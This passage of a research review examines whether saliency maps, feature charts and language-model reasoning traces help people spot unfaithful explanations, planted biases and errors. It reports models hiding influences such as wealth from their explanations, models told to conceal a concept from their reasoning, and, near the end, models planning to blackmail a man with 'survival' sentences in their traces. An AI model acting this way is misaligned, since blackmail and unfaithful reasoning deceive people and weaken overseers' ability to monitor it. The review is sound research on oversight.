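*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) is probably the most direct comparison. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then labelled them again with a classifier's label beside each. Some participants also saw four highlighted words per tweet. Faithful highlights marked the words that most influenced the classifier, and unfaithful highlights marked random words. Participants did not know which kind they had. The analysis covered 286 people, split between three classifiers of very different accuracy.

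The researchers checked how faithful the highlights were by giving each classifier only the four highlighted words. The classifiers reproduced their original labels at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with random ones. The random highlights were therefore much less faithful, but they still contained some information, since guessing would match the original labels 50% of the time.

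The main behavioural measure was the share of opportunities in which people changed their own label to match the classifier's.

| Classifier | Highlights | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | Faithful | 32% | 36% |
| 97% accurate | Random | 19% | 17% |
| 97% accurate | None | 26% | 6% |
| 76% accurate | Faithful | 27% | 12% |
| 76% accurate | Random | 19% | 13% |
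| 76% accurate | None | 33% | 11% |

With the better classifier, people who saw faithful highlights followed its labels more often than people who saw random highlights, both when the labels were right and when they were wrong. This fits the pattern described earlier, in which an explanation reassures people and makes them more willing to accept any label. The figures for wrong labels are uncertain, however, because the better classifier made so few mistakes that each person saw only about one. With roughly 32 people per group, the difference between 36% following wrong labels with faithful highlights and 17% with random ones is about six people.

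With the 76% classifier, faithful highlights did not change how often people followed it into an error. People shown random highlights were twice as likely as those shown faithful ones to abandon a mistake they had shared with the classifier (19% against 9%), but they also gave up more of the right answers they had shared with it (5% against 1%). In the questionnaire, they reported less trust and understanding. With the 97% classifier, random highlights did not lower reported trust compared with faithful ones. People seem to have noticed that highlights were meaningless mainly when the classifier's errors gave them a reason to look.

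The third classifier was right only 3% of the time, and people distrusted it whatever it highlighted. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations cannot trick users into trusting a bad classifier. That conclusion is safe only for classifiers that get nearly every tweet wrong, and anybody can see that those are bad without an explanation.

A larger experiment, in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), had 1,058 people guess ages from photographs, in some conditions with a model's estimate and a saliency map. One group saw faithful maps, which mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face. A second group saw maps from another model, trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age. That model had learned a spurious feature, and its maps often marked the wall behind the person. A third group saw random blobs near the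 edge of the picture. All three groups saw estimates from the same good model, and nobody told them that a map might be faulty.

| Condition | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| No help from the model | 10.0 |
| Model's estimate only | 8.4 |
| Estimate and faithful map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and map from the other model | 8.5 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 |

The three maps ranked in the order one would hope for, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so a large effect is unlikely, but it could easily have missed an effect of half a year. Trust, measured by how close people's guesses came to the model's estimate, did not differ significantly either, even when the estimate was poor.

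Participants also answered a single question about how easy the maps were to understand and how reasonable they seemed. The average ratings were 5.37 out of 7 for the faithful maps, 5.05 for those from the other model and 4.71 for the random ones. These combined ratings are hard to interpret because a map showing a blob in a corner is easy to understand but unreasonable.

Some people did notice the faults. One participant thought the model had recognised faces poorly, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". In terms of the four steps, this person had extracted the information and recognised a fault, but had not acted on it. That was the right choice in this experiment, because the bad maps came with estimates from a good model, and anyone who rejected an estimate because of its map would usually have done worse. Chu and colleagues kept the estimates the same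 to isolate the effect of the map, but this also meant that a bad map was no longer a sign of a bad estimate.

Thirty people predicting the grades of new pupils made appropriate decisions about equally often with faithful and unfaithful charts, and more often with either than with no chart. For this study, *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues took charts from LIME and from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the input features. They edited the charts by hand to agree or disagree with the features that mattered most to the model. But the task also directed participants to the true ranking of features, which may have made up for an unfaithful chart.

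### Telling people how faithful an explanation is

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) told participants how faithful each explanation was, whereas participants in the earlier experiments had to judge the explanations for themselves. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to recommend or reject image classifiers, each shown with a saliency map and a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The map was based on a simple model that imitated the classifier, and the score represented how often the two gave the same or a similar output on slightly altered versions of the image.

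The researchers made up the classifiers and told participants that each was 97% accurate. They also drew the maps themselves in Adobe Illustrator and assigned them very low or very high scores, such as 0.05 or 0.95. This let them pair high and low scores with maps that marked the right or the wrong part of the image.

One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, where the doctors were the experts. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, where the students were the experts because the researchers had taught them, but not the doctors, how to do it. Participants rated each classifier from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much the average rating rose when the map marked the right area instead of the wrong one, and when the score was high instead of low.

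| Group | Right area, high score | Right area, low score | High score, right area | High score, wrong area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students taught about butterflies | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors not taught about butterflies | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether the map agrees with what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong, since all four of their responses to the marked area were statistically significant. The evidence about laypeople is weak, since only one of their four responses to the score was significant (the 0.80 in the last row).

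An ideal overseer would use the score to decide how much weight to give the map. If the score is high, a map of the wrong area is a good reason to reject the classifier. If the score is low, the map reveals little about the classifier, so the marked area should make no difference. The experts responded well to high-scoring maps but not to low-scoring ones. A map of the right area still raised their ratings by more than a point when its score showed that it was unreliable.

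The one significant result for laypeople is more worrying than the conclusion suggests. When the map marked the wrong area, a high score raised the untaught doctors' ratings by 0.80. It should have lowered them, because it confirmed that the classifier was using the wrong area. The doctors could not tell that the area was wrong, and they apparently took the score as a sign of the classifier's quality.

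This experiment tests whether people can use a faithfulness label. Readers of ordinary explanations would have to perceive faithfulness without one, which the experiment does not test. Labels may also be hard to provide for current language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. A label based on one of these tests would therefore partly reflect the choice of test.

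### False explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent justification for almost anything, so a false explanation from one can look more plausible than a random highlight. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from AI assistants. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which sometimes gave reasons for them. The researchers instructed the models to give deliberately false explanations for some suggestions, and did not tell participants which ones.

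When participants rated the responses one at a time, their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. When they ranked responses side by side, they trusted the deliberately false explanations less than the ordinary ones. They still ranked a false explanation above a response that contained no reasons, only a claim of careful thought.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may be able to identify misleading replies when they can compare them, but are poor at it when they see one at a time. An overseer usually sees only one reply, so the individual ratings are closer to practice than the rankings. The rankings are also weak evidence that anyone perceived faithfulness, because the researchers assumed, without testing, that the ordinary explanations were faithful, and the false ones may have read worse. Choosing a headline also has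 no wrong answer, so there was no error to catch.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to decide whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last, and then showed them the predictions of a supposed AI system. The predictions were right half the time. One group also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. These explanations had no connection to how the researchers had produced the predictions.

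Both groups switched to the system's answer in only 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. When switching would have been a mistake, people did it 9% of the time without an explanation and 7% with one. The group with explanations still reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people completed that questionnaire, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Nobody remarked that some explanations cited things like the singer's delivery, although the system was supposedly given only the artist, country and lyrics. The study had no group with faithful explanations, so it can only show how people treat invented ones. Participants had also chosen an answer first, which may explain why they rarely switched.

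In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) tested whether people can perceive faithfulness. Eight participants rated explanations of 100 hate-speech classifications, and their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with a measure of actual faithfulness. The study, a master's thesis, is very small, and its faithfulness measure has a more serious problem. The measure compares an explanation with the words that human annotators marked as the reason for a label, so, like the saliency-map scores based on hand-drawn boxes, it measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the model. The result therefore shows only that participants' ratings did not track that agreement. A more useful finding is that participants trusted wrong classifications 96% to 98% as much as right ones.

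More recent experiments with language models often vary whether the reasoning is sound without establishing whether it is faithful. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), for example, people who missed an error in a model's reasoning trusted the model nearly as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Readers who trust a false explanation may therefore do so only because they agree with its conclusion.

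### Whether the source of the highlights affects error detection

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, measured error detection more directly. They used BERT, an early language model, to answer questions about short passages. Each of the 136 participants judged eight answers, four of them wrong. Each group saw the passages with highlights from one of two methods that trace BERT's output back to individual words, with highlights made by people, or with no highlights.

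The people who made the highlights had answered the questions themselves and marked the text that supported their answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their highlights were plausible, but they did not know how BERT worked, so the highlights could match its reasons only by coincidence. Participants believed all the highlights came from an AI.

| Highlights | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
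| First machine method (integrated gradients) | 97 of 120 (81%) |
| Second machine method (conservative LRP) | 87 of 120 (73%) |
| Made by people | 92 of 128 (72%) |
| None | 95 of 120 (79%) |

Participants found the human highlights more helpful than those of either machine method (by 1.2 points out of 5 for integrated gradients), but did not judge answers any better with them. The differences in the table are not statistically significant. Integrated gradients' nine-percentage-point advantage over the human highlights is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 19 points. Even if the advantage is real, people did about as well with no highlights, so integrated gradients would have avoided the harm of a more persuasive explanation without helping anyone catch errors.

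Pafla and colleagues suspect that people checked the answers more carefully when the highlights looked unhelpful, and participants did take longer with integrated gradients. In that case, lower plausibility would have caused the extra checking, and random highlights might cause it too. The researchers did not measure how faithful the machine highlights were to BERT, so we know only that the highlights came from its computations.

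Over the whole experiment, which included further groups with written explanations, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.7, which means they could tell the two apart fairly well. Participants who trusted the AI more were less accurate at judging its answers. This relationship might weaken or reverse with a more reliable model, because half the answers in the experiment were wrong, which favored distrust.

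### What these comparisons can and cannot show

| Study | Less faithful version | Faithfulness label | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Rules that omit race and gender | No | Willingness to deploy | Omission hid the bias |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Random words | No | Trust and changed labels | Faithful highlights increased agreement with the best classifier, right or wrong |
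| Chu and colleagues | Maps from another model, or random | No | Accuracy and trust | No significant difference |
| Wang and colleagues | Charts altered by hand | No | Accuracy and trust | No significant difference |
| Han and colleagues | Low score on an invented map | Yes | Recommendation | Experts followed the map, and laypeople responded weakly to the score |
| Sharma and colleagues | Deliberately false reasons | No | Trust | Lower only in side-by-side ranking |
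| Spillner and colleagues | Invented reasons, compared with none | No | Switching and trust | No significant difference |
| Aziz | Less overlap with annotators' words | No | Perceived faithfulness | Almost no correlation |
| Pafla and colleagues | Highlights made by people | No | Judging answers | No significant difference |

The bail experiment clearly shows that leaving a damning fact out of an explanation stops people from objecting to it. The effects of faithfulness and plausibility are much harder to separate in comparisons of this kind. Highlighting a random word or a patch of wall is less faithful than a proper highlight, but it also looks worse. In the bail experiment, the misleading rules looked better than the accurate ones. In both cases people tended to favour whatever looked right, so plausibility alone could explain most of the results. Papenmeier and colleagues call for a test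 of explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful.

Taking explanations from better and worse language models would not solve this. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that models with more faithful explanations also tended to write more plausible ones, as judged by GPT-4o, though the sample was small. Researchers would have to vary faithfulness and plausibility separately. Han and colleagues did this with invented models and a label, but the new experiments would need real models and no label. They would also need both sound and flawed outputs, to count false alarms as well as caught flaws.

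Such an experiment would have to be large. In the study by Pafla and colleagues, people rejected 52% of wrong answers. If a more faithful explanation raised that by nine percentage points, as in the invented example at the start, researchers would need about 470 judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. They would need more if each person judged several answers. Pafla and colleagues had about 60, so their null result, like several others in the table, does not rule out an effect large enough to matter in practice.

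## Using explanations to find hidden biases in a model

A model can be right for a bad reason. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a network that detected hip fractures by relying on the type of scanner that took the X-ray. Anyone checking its diagnoses one at a time might have found few errors, and would have had no warning that it could fail at a hospital with other scanners. Knowing the right answer doesn't help an overseer catch this kind of fault, so the explanation matters more than usual.

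### Planting a bias and asking people to find it

To test whether explanations expose such faults, researchers plant one. A full experiment has four stages:

1. Alter the training data so that an irrelevant feature predicts the label.
2. Confirm that the trained model relies on that feature.
3. Check that the explanation method reveals it.
4. Show people the model's outputs and explanations, and ask whether the model is fit for use.

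For the second stage, Adebayo and colleagues calculate a "spurious score". They take images that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to the class linked with it, add the feature, and measure the fraction of images that the model switches to that class. If adding a hospital tag to 200 X-rays makes the model switch on 180 of them, the score is 0.9. They call a model biased if it scores above 0.85, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for every feature and class they test.

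*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, reported an encouraging early result. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it labelled any animal on snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them right, to graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, more than a third of the students trusted the classifier, and slightly under half mentioned that it might be using snow. Trust dropped substantially after they saw explanations of the same predictions. But the students never saw a sound classifier, so the explanations may have made them suspicious of classifiers in general.

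Extra attention is unlikely to explain why informative maps help people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a control for this in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, which included a similar husky-and-wolf classifier. Some participants received uninformative explanations, and they predicted the classifier's outputs less well than participants who received none.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, did include a sound model. They first pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they removed the animals, the network still gave the label that matched the background 97% of the time. To check 15 explanation methods, they compared the map for each picture with the background of a map for the same scene without the animal. The average visual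 similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical, so the maps marked the background.

The experiment with people used a different network, which sorted dogs into ten breeds. In the biased version, each breed had its own scene, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw four dogs at a time, with the model's labels and saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The average ratings depended on the method used to make the maps.

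| Method | Sound model | Biased model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

Participants firmly rejected other faulty models, such as one trained on shuffled labels, and mostly cited the wrong labels as their reason. The biased model labeled pictures with the scenery it had learned to associate with each label, so its labels would usually be right and participants had to detect the bias from the maps. Most participants said that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model.

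Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps. The average ratings are somewhat more favorable to the maps, since two of the three methods had a gap of at least 1.5 points between the sound model and the biased one. The experiment had no group without maps, so part of the gap may reflect the odd pasted backgrounds, although the pictures alone can't explain why ratings differed between methods. *Two4Two* (2021) suggests a suitable baseline, in which 30 participants looked for a model's biases using only a grid of images arranged by the model's score.

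### Known and unknown faults

The testers in that experiment saw the planted background in every picture of the biased model. In practice, a tester may never see the feature a model relies on. Suppose a model relies on a hospital tag that appears on one X-ray in twenty. A tester who inspects ten maps has a 40% chance of seeing at least one tag. To catch the bias, the tester must also be looking at the map for the class that the tag predicts, and must recognize a highlighted tag as a problem.

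Adebayo and colleagues (2022) planted three features (a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Saliency maps marked the tag and the stripes when a biased model relied on them. The maps mostly failed to mark the blur, and their similarity to a map marking only the blur was between 0.13 and 0.35.

The maps also marked tags that the model ignored. For SmoothGrad, the similarity to a map that marks only the tag was:

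| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

For knees and dogs, the two kinds of model give nearly the same result, so a highlighted tag is hardly evidence that the model relies on it. Reading the map more carefully would not help much, because the map lacks the information. The 2020 paper's check could not reveal this problem because it tested only whether maps mark a background that the model uses, not whether they also mark one that it does not use.

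Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. They warned only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious features. Participants saw predictions either alone or with one of three aids: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the tester defines with example images. The table shows median ratings.

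| Aid | No warning, sound model | No warning, biased model | Warning, sound model | Warning, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three aids lowered the median participant's rating of the biased model from 4 to 3, but none led that participant to reject it. With a warning, only TCAV lowered the rating to 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people need to know the feature in advance, and that even then most methods don't help them enough.

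The warning may have done less than this suggests. With TCAV, the median rating for the biased model was one point below that for the sound one, whether or not participants had been warned. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, which looks more like general suspicion than a better ability to tell the models apart. But medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a real improvement.

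TCAV also works only for concepts that somebody thinks to test. On the hand X-rays, the researchers tested the regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist. The scores for these regions did not differ detectably between models that relied on a planted feature and models that did not, so a tester who never thought of the tag would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Clinicians advised by a biased model

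Testers know they are judging a model, whereas a doctor is usually judging a patient, with the model as one source of advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied this situation in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

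Each clinician first judged two patients without a model, then six more with a model's predictions. Three of those six predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. For 226 of the clinicians, the predictions also came with heatmaps of the X-ray.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the team made one of the biased models by training it to predict age from X-rays and presenting its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The model therefore gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

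Clinicians without a model were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows how much the models changed that accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). That interval ranges from making the loss about a quarter larger to recovering nearly two-thirds of it, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But clinicians who saw the heatmaps still did clearly worse with the biased model than with no model.

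According to The Hospitalist, the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patient did not have. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was not working properly.

One possible reason they did not is that a heatmap shows where a model found its evidence, but not what it found there. It can highlight a collarbone without showing that the model is using the bone as a sign of age. The clinician has to infer that a model relying on bones cannot be detecting pneumonia, and then disregard its prediction. We can't tell from the trial whether clinicians missed the bright bones or saw them and drew no conclusion. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, which left little chance to spot a pattern across patients.

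### Protected features and their proxies

Readers have to infer much less from a chart that lists "gender" among a model's reasons than from an image that highlights a collarbone. In the bail experiment, where the rules mentioned race and gender outright, most law students rejected the model. But many biased models rely on a proxy, a feature that stands in for the protected one.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared the two cases using real records of small loans. The researchers added a made-up gender to each applicant, so that men repaid on time more often than women. For some participants, the model used gender directly; for others, it used the applicant's university, and some universities were women's colleges. The 350 participants each saw ten applicants with the model's predictions and judged who would repay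 on time. Just over 200 of them also saw a chart of how much each feature had pushed the prediction up or down.

The researchers calculated the charts from the weights of a simple model, so the charts were accurate for the features they showed, though they left out some others. The study is therefore unusually informative about how people use a faithful explanation.

Goyal and colleagues measured fairness as the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men. The model approved two of five women and three of five men, a ratio of 0.67. A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact under US anti-discrimination law.

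When the chart showed gender, participants recognised the model's unfairness more often than people who had no chart, but they also approved fewer women. When the chart showed the university, they also approved fewer women than people with no chart, but were no more aware of the unfairness. Their decisions were still fairer than the model's, but the faithful charts moved them closer to its biased decisions. The charts raised accuracy, but only as measured against data in which the researchers had made women less likely to repay.

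Participants' comments suggest how this happened. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Another noted that a mixed university "is listed as a good one". These participants understood the information correctly, but took it as a fact about the university rather than as evidence about the model. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after they could no longer see the model's predictions.

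Noticing a protected feature does not guarantee better decisions either. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) studied people who received a model's recommendations about other people's occupations. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that participants overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted words relevant to the job. These overrides were no more accurate. Participants apparently treated a mention of gender as a reason to distrust the model in general. Schoeffer and colleagues found that when the highlighted words looked relevant, people relied on the model in ways that reinforced errors in line with stereotypes.

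### Influences that language models leave out

Goyal and colleagues' charts necessarily showed gender when the model used it, but language models write their own explanations and can leave out anything. Matton and colleagues look for such omissions by comparing the concepts that influence an answer with those the explanation cites. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times.

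One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man volunteering for a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say which man is generally incompetent, or that this is undetermined. The table shows how much each concept affected the answer, on a scale starting at 0, and how often explanations implied that the concept mattered.

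| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Cited by GPT-3.5 | Effect on GPT-4o | Cited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had little effect on its answers, and never cited wealth, which had the largest effect. Its faithfulness score on this question is −0.34. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 because the concept its explanations always cited did have a large effect, but they almost never mentioned the influence of wealth. Someone checking for social bias would learn more from the last row of the table than from either score.

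The explanations omitted two kinds of influence, one arguably a safeguard and the other a bias. Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help, probably because mentioning wealth had triggered training that discourages answers about social groups. When the researchers instead swapped which man was rich, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man who had asked for help, who was now the rich one. Across 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 had the highest score of the three models tested, although its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

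The method can also find omissions unrelated to social identity. On a question about a teenager with an apparent eating disorder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, even though it affected the model's answer more than any other concept.

The method tests every concept that the second model finds in a question, so nobody has to suspect beforehand that wealth or gender affects the answers. It would still miss influences that are not concepts in the question, such as the order of the options. It also needs hundreds of answers to each question.

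Reading a model's reasoning for signs of prejudice may not be enough either. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five language models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6, so a model's reasoning can appear unbiased while its answers are biased.

There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people look for influences that a language model has left unstated. Recent work has concentrated on automating the search. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), for instance, presents a pipeline for detecting biases that models do not mention. To validate it, the researchers compared two versions of a model, one told to let a particular concept sway its loan decisions while hiding this from its reasoning, and the other told to discuss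 the concept openly. It is not known how often a person reading the first version's reasoning would notice the concept's influence.

### Whether training or a list of suspects would help

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these participants did not know what to look for, and that training or a list of suspect features would fix this. The bail experiment partly supports this reply, because the law students knew in advance which features to object to.

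After participants had judged ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told them all that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some of those whose model used universities also learned which universities were linked with women. Participants then judged ten more applicants. Those whose charts showed the university recognized unfairness more often and approved women at a higher rate than before. Without charts, people who learned about both the bias and the universities also recognized unfairness more often, but their decisions did not become fairer.

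People given both charts and warnings recognised more unfairness than people given neither, but their decisions were no fairer. The warnings seem mainly to have undone the harm that the charts had caused. Even an explicit warning did not sway some participants, one of whom wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

The evidence on training is indirect because none of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive it. Most of the 54 testers in the first study by Adebayo and colleagues had machine learning experience, and they still hesitated over the biased model. Training people to read a map would also help little if the map marks the tag whether or not the model uses it.

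A list of suspected biases also makes the explanation less necessary. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can add the tag to a few hundred X-rays and count how often the output changes, as Adebayo and colleagues do to calculate their spurious score. This gives a clearer answer than anyone's impression of a saliency map. Explanations would be most valuable for suggesting biases that nobody had thought of, but the results are weakest for that use.

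Explanations may still be more useful as a first step toward finding a bias than these experiments suggest. In the study of 200 people, those who had no warning became less confident in the biased model when they saw explanations, even though they did not reject it. Such doubt could lead someone to test the model properly, but participants had no way to do that and had to give a verdict immediately.

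## Finding mistakes in a model's written reasoning

A reasoning trace is in plain English, so its information should be much easier to extract than a heatmap's. A reader might use it to work out which considerations led the model to its answer, or to spot a false step. In experiments, people have been poor at identifying the considerations. They are fairly good at spotting mistakes that are written in the trace, but much worse at noticing when something is missing.

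### Which sentences the model relied on

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied the first task with a step-removal test:

1. A model solves a problem, and the researchers split its trace into sentences.
2. They pick a target sentence and delete one earlier sentence, leaving everything else before the target in place.
3. The model writes the target sentence again, working from the shortened trace.
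4. If the new sentence means something different from the original, the target depended on the deleted sentence.

The researchers never delete the sentence just before the target, because the model would write that sentence again. They also make the model always choose its most likely next word, so that chance cannot alter the result. A second language model rates how similar the old and new sentences are, and the researchers keep only the pairs rated clearly similar or clearly different.

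In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to say how many metres that makes. After a few sentences it wrote the target, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which of these earlier sentences would change the target if it were missing:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
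- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

They also saw that the replacement sentence would begin "So first, maybe I should find ..." The right answer is C, because without it the model starts planning a calculation instead of listing the facts. B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres, but the model can still read that figure in the question.

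Eighty people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions of this kind about traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and spending longer on a question did not help. The most popular answer to a question was right about 40% of the time, and it was no more reliable on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed.

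The average combines a score of 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces with one of 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. The lower score suggests that readers of Qwen's traces shared a mistaken idea of how the sentences were connected, though each score is based on only about 25 questions.

One objection to this test is that an overseer seldom needs to know why a model wrote one sentence rather than another. Deleting C changes what the model writes next about James, but almost certainly not its final answer of 540 metres. Both models solved every problem in the study, and Levy and colleagues did not measure whether any deletion changed an answer. In another question, about the price of 16 glasses, the target was "Wait, is that right?" and the sentence it depended on was "Okay, let's see." An overseer should ignore that opening and check the arithmetic, but someone who did so would have failed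 the test.

Final answers seem less sensitive to changes in the reasoning than individual sentences are. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took traces in which nine open models had solved a problem, altered them at one of five points, and let the model continue. The changes included inserting gibberish, a Wikipedia paragraph or a false mathematical claim. In most cases the model still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts. So a reader who finds a false step in a trace cannot conclude that the answer is wrong.

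However, one of their results supports Levy and colleagues. Accuracy fell when a second model paraphrased the trace so far, keeping its content. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which help a model notice and correct its mistakes. Phrases that look like filler can therefore affect the answer. In the question about the glasses, deleting "Okay, let's see" led the model to state its total instead of doubting it. The total was right, but on a harder problem the same change might leave a mistake uncorrected.

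A better test would measure each sentence's effect on the final answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure this separately from the effect on later sentences, by having the model rewrite the rest of its trace many times from a chosen point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, add a correction for the fact that a model often makes a deleted point again later. They keep resampling until the point appears nowhere in the trace, and then calculate

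importance = D(decisions when the point never appears ‖ decisions when the sentence is present)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of decisions are identical. They also found that sentences written by hand or copied from elsewhere had little effect on a model's decisions, while replacements that the model itself had generated had much more. Artificial edits, which include deletions, may therefore give a misleading picture of what a model relies on.

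Macar and colleagues applied their measure to four models in a scenario where the model can blackmail a man over an affair. Some of the traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which many readers would take as the motive. These sentences had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, so the models made nearly the same decisions without them. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. An overseer who watched for talk of survival would therefore be relying on sentences that had little effect on the decision.

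No people took part in that experiment, and nobody appears to have repeated the human test using effects on the final answer. The objection is a good reason to give the 29% figure little weight. But the blackmail results suggest that readers could also be wrong about which statements influence a decision.

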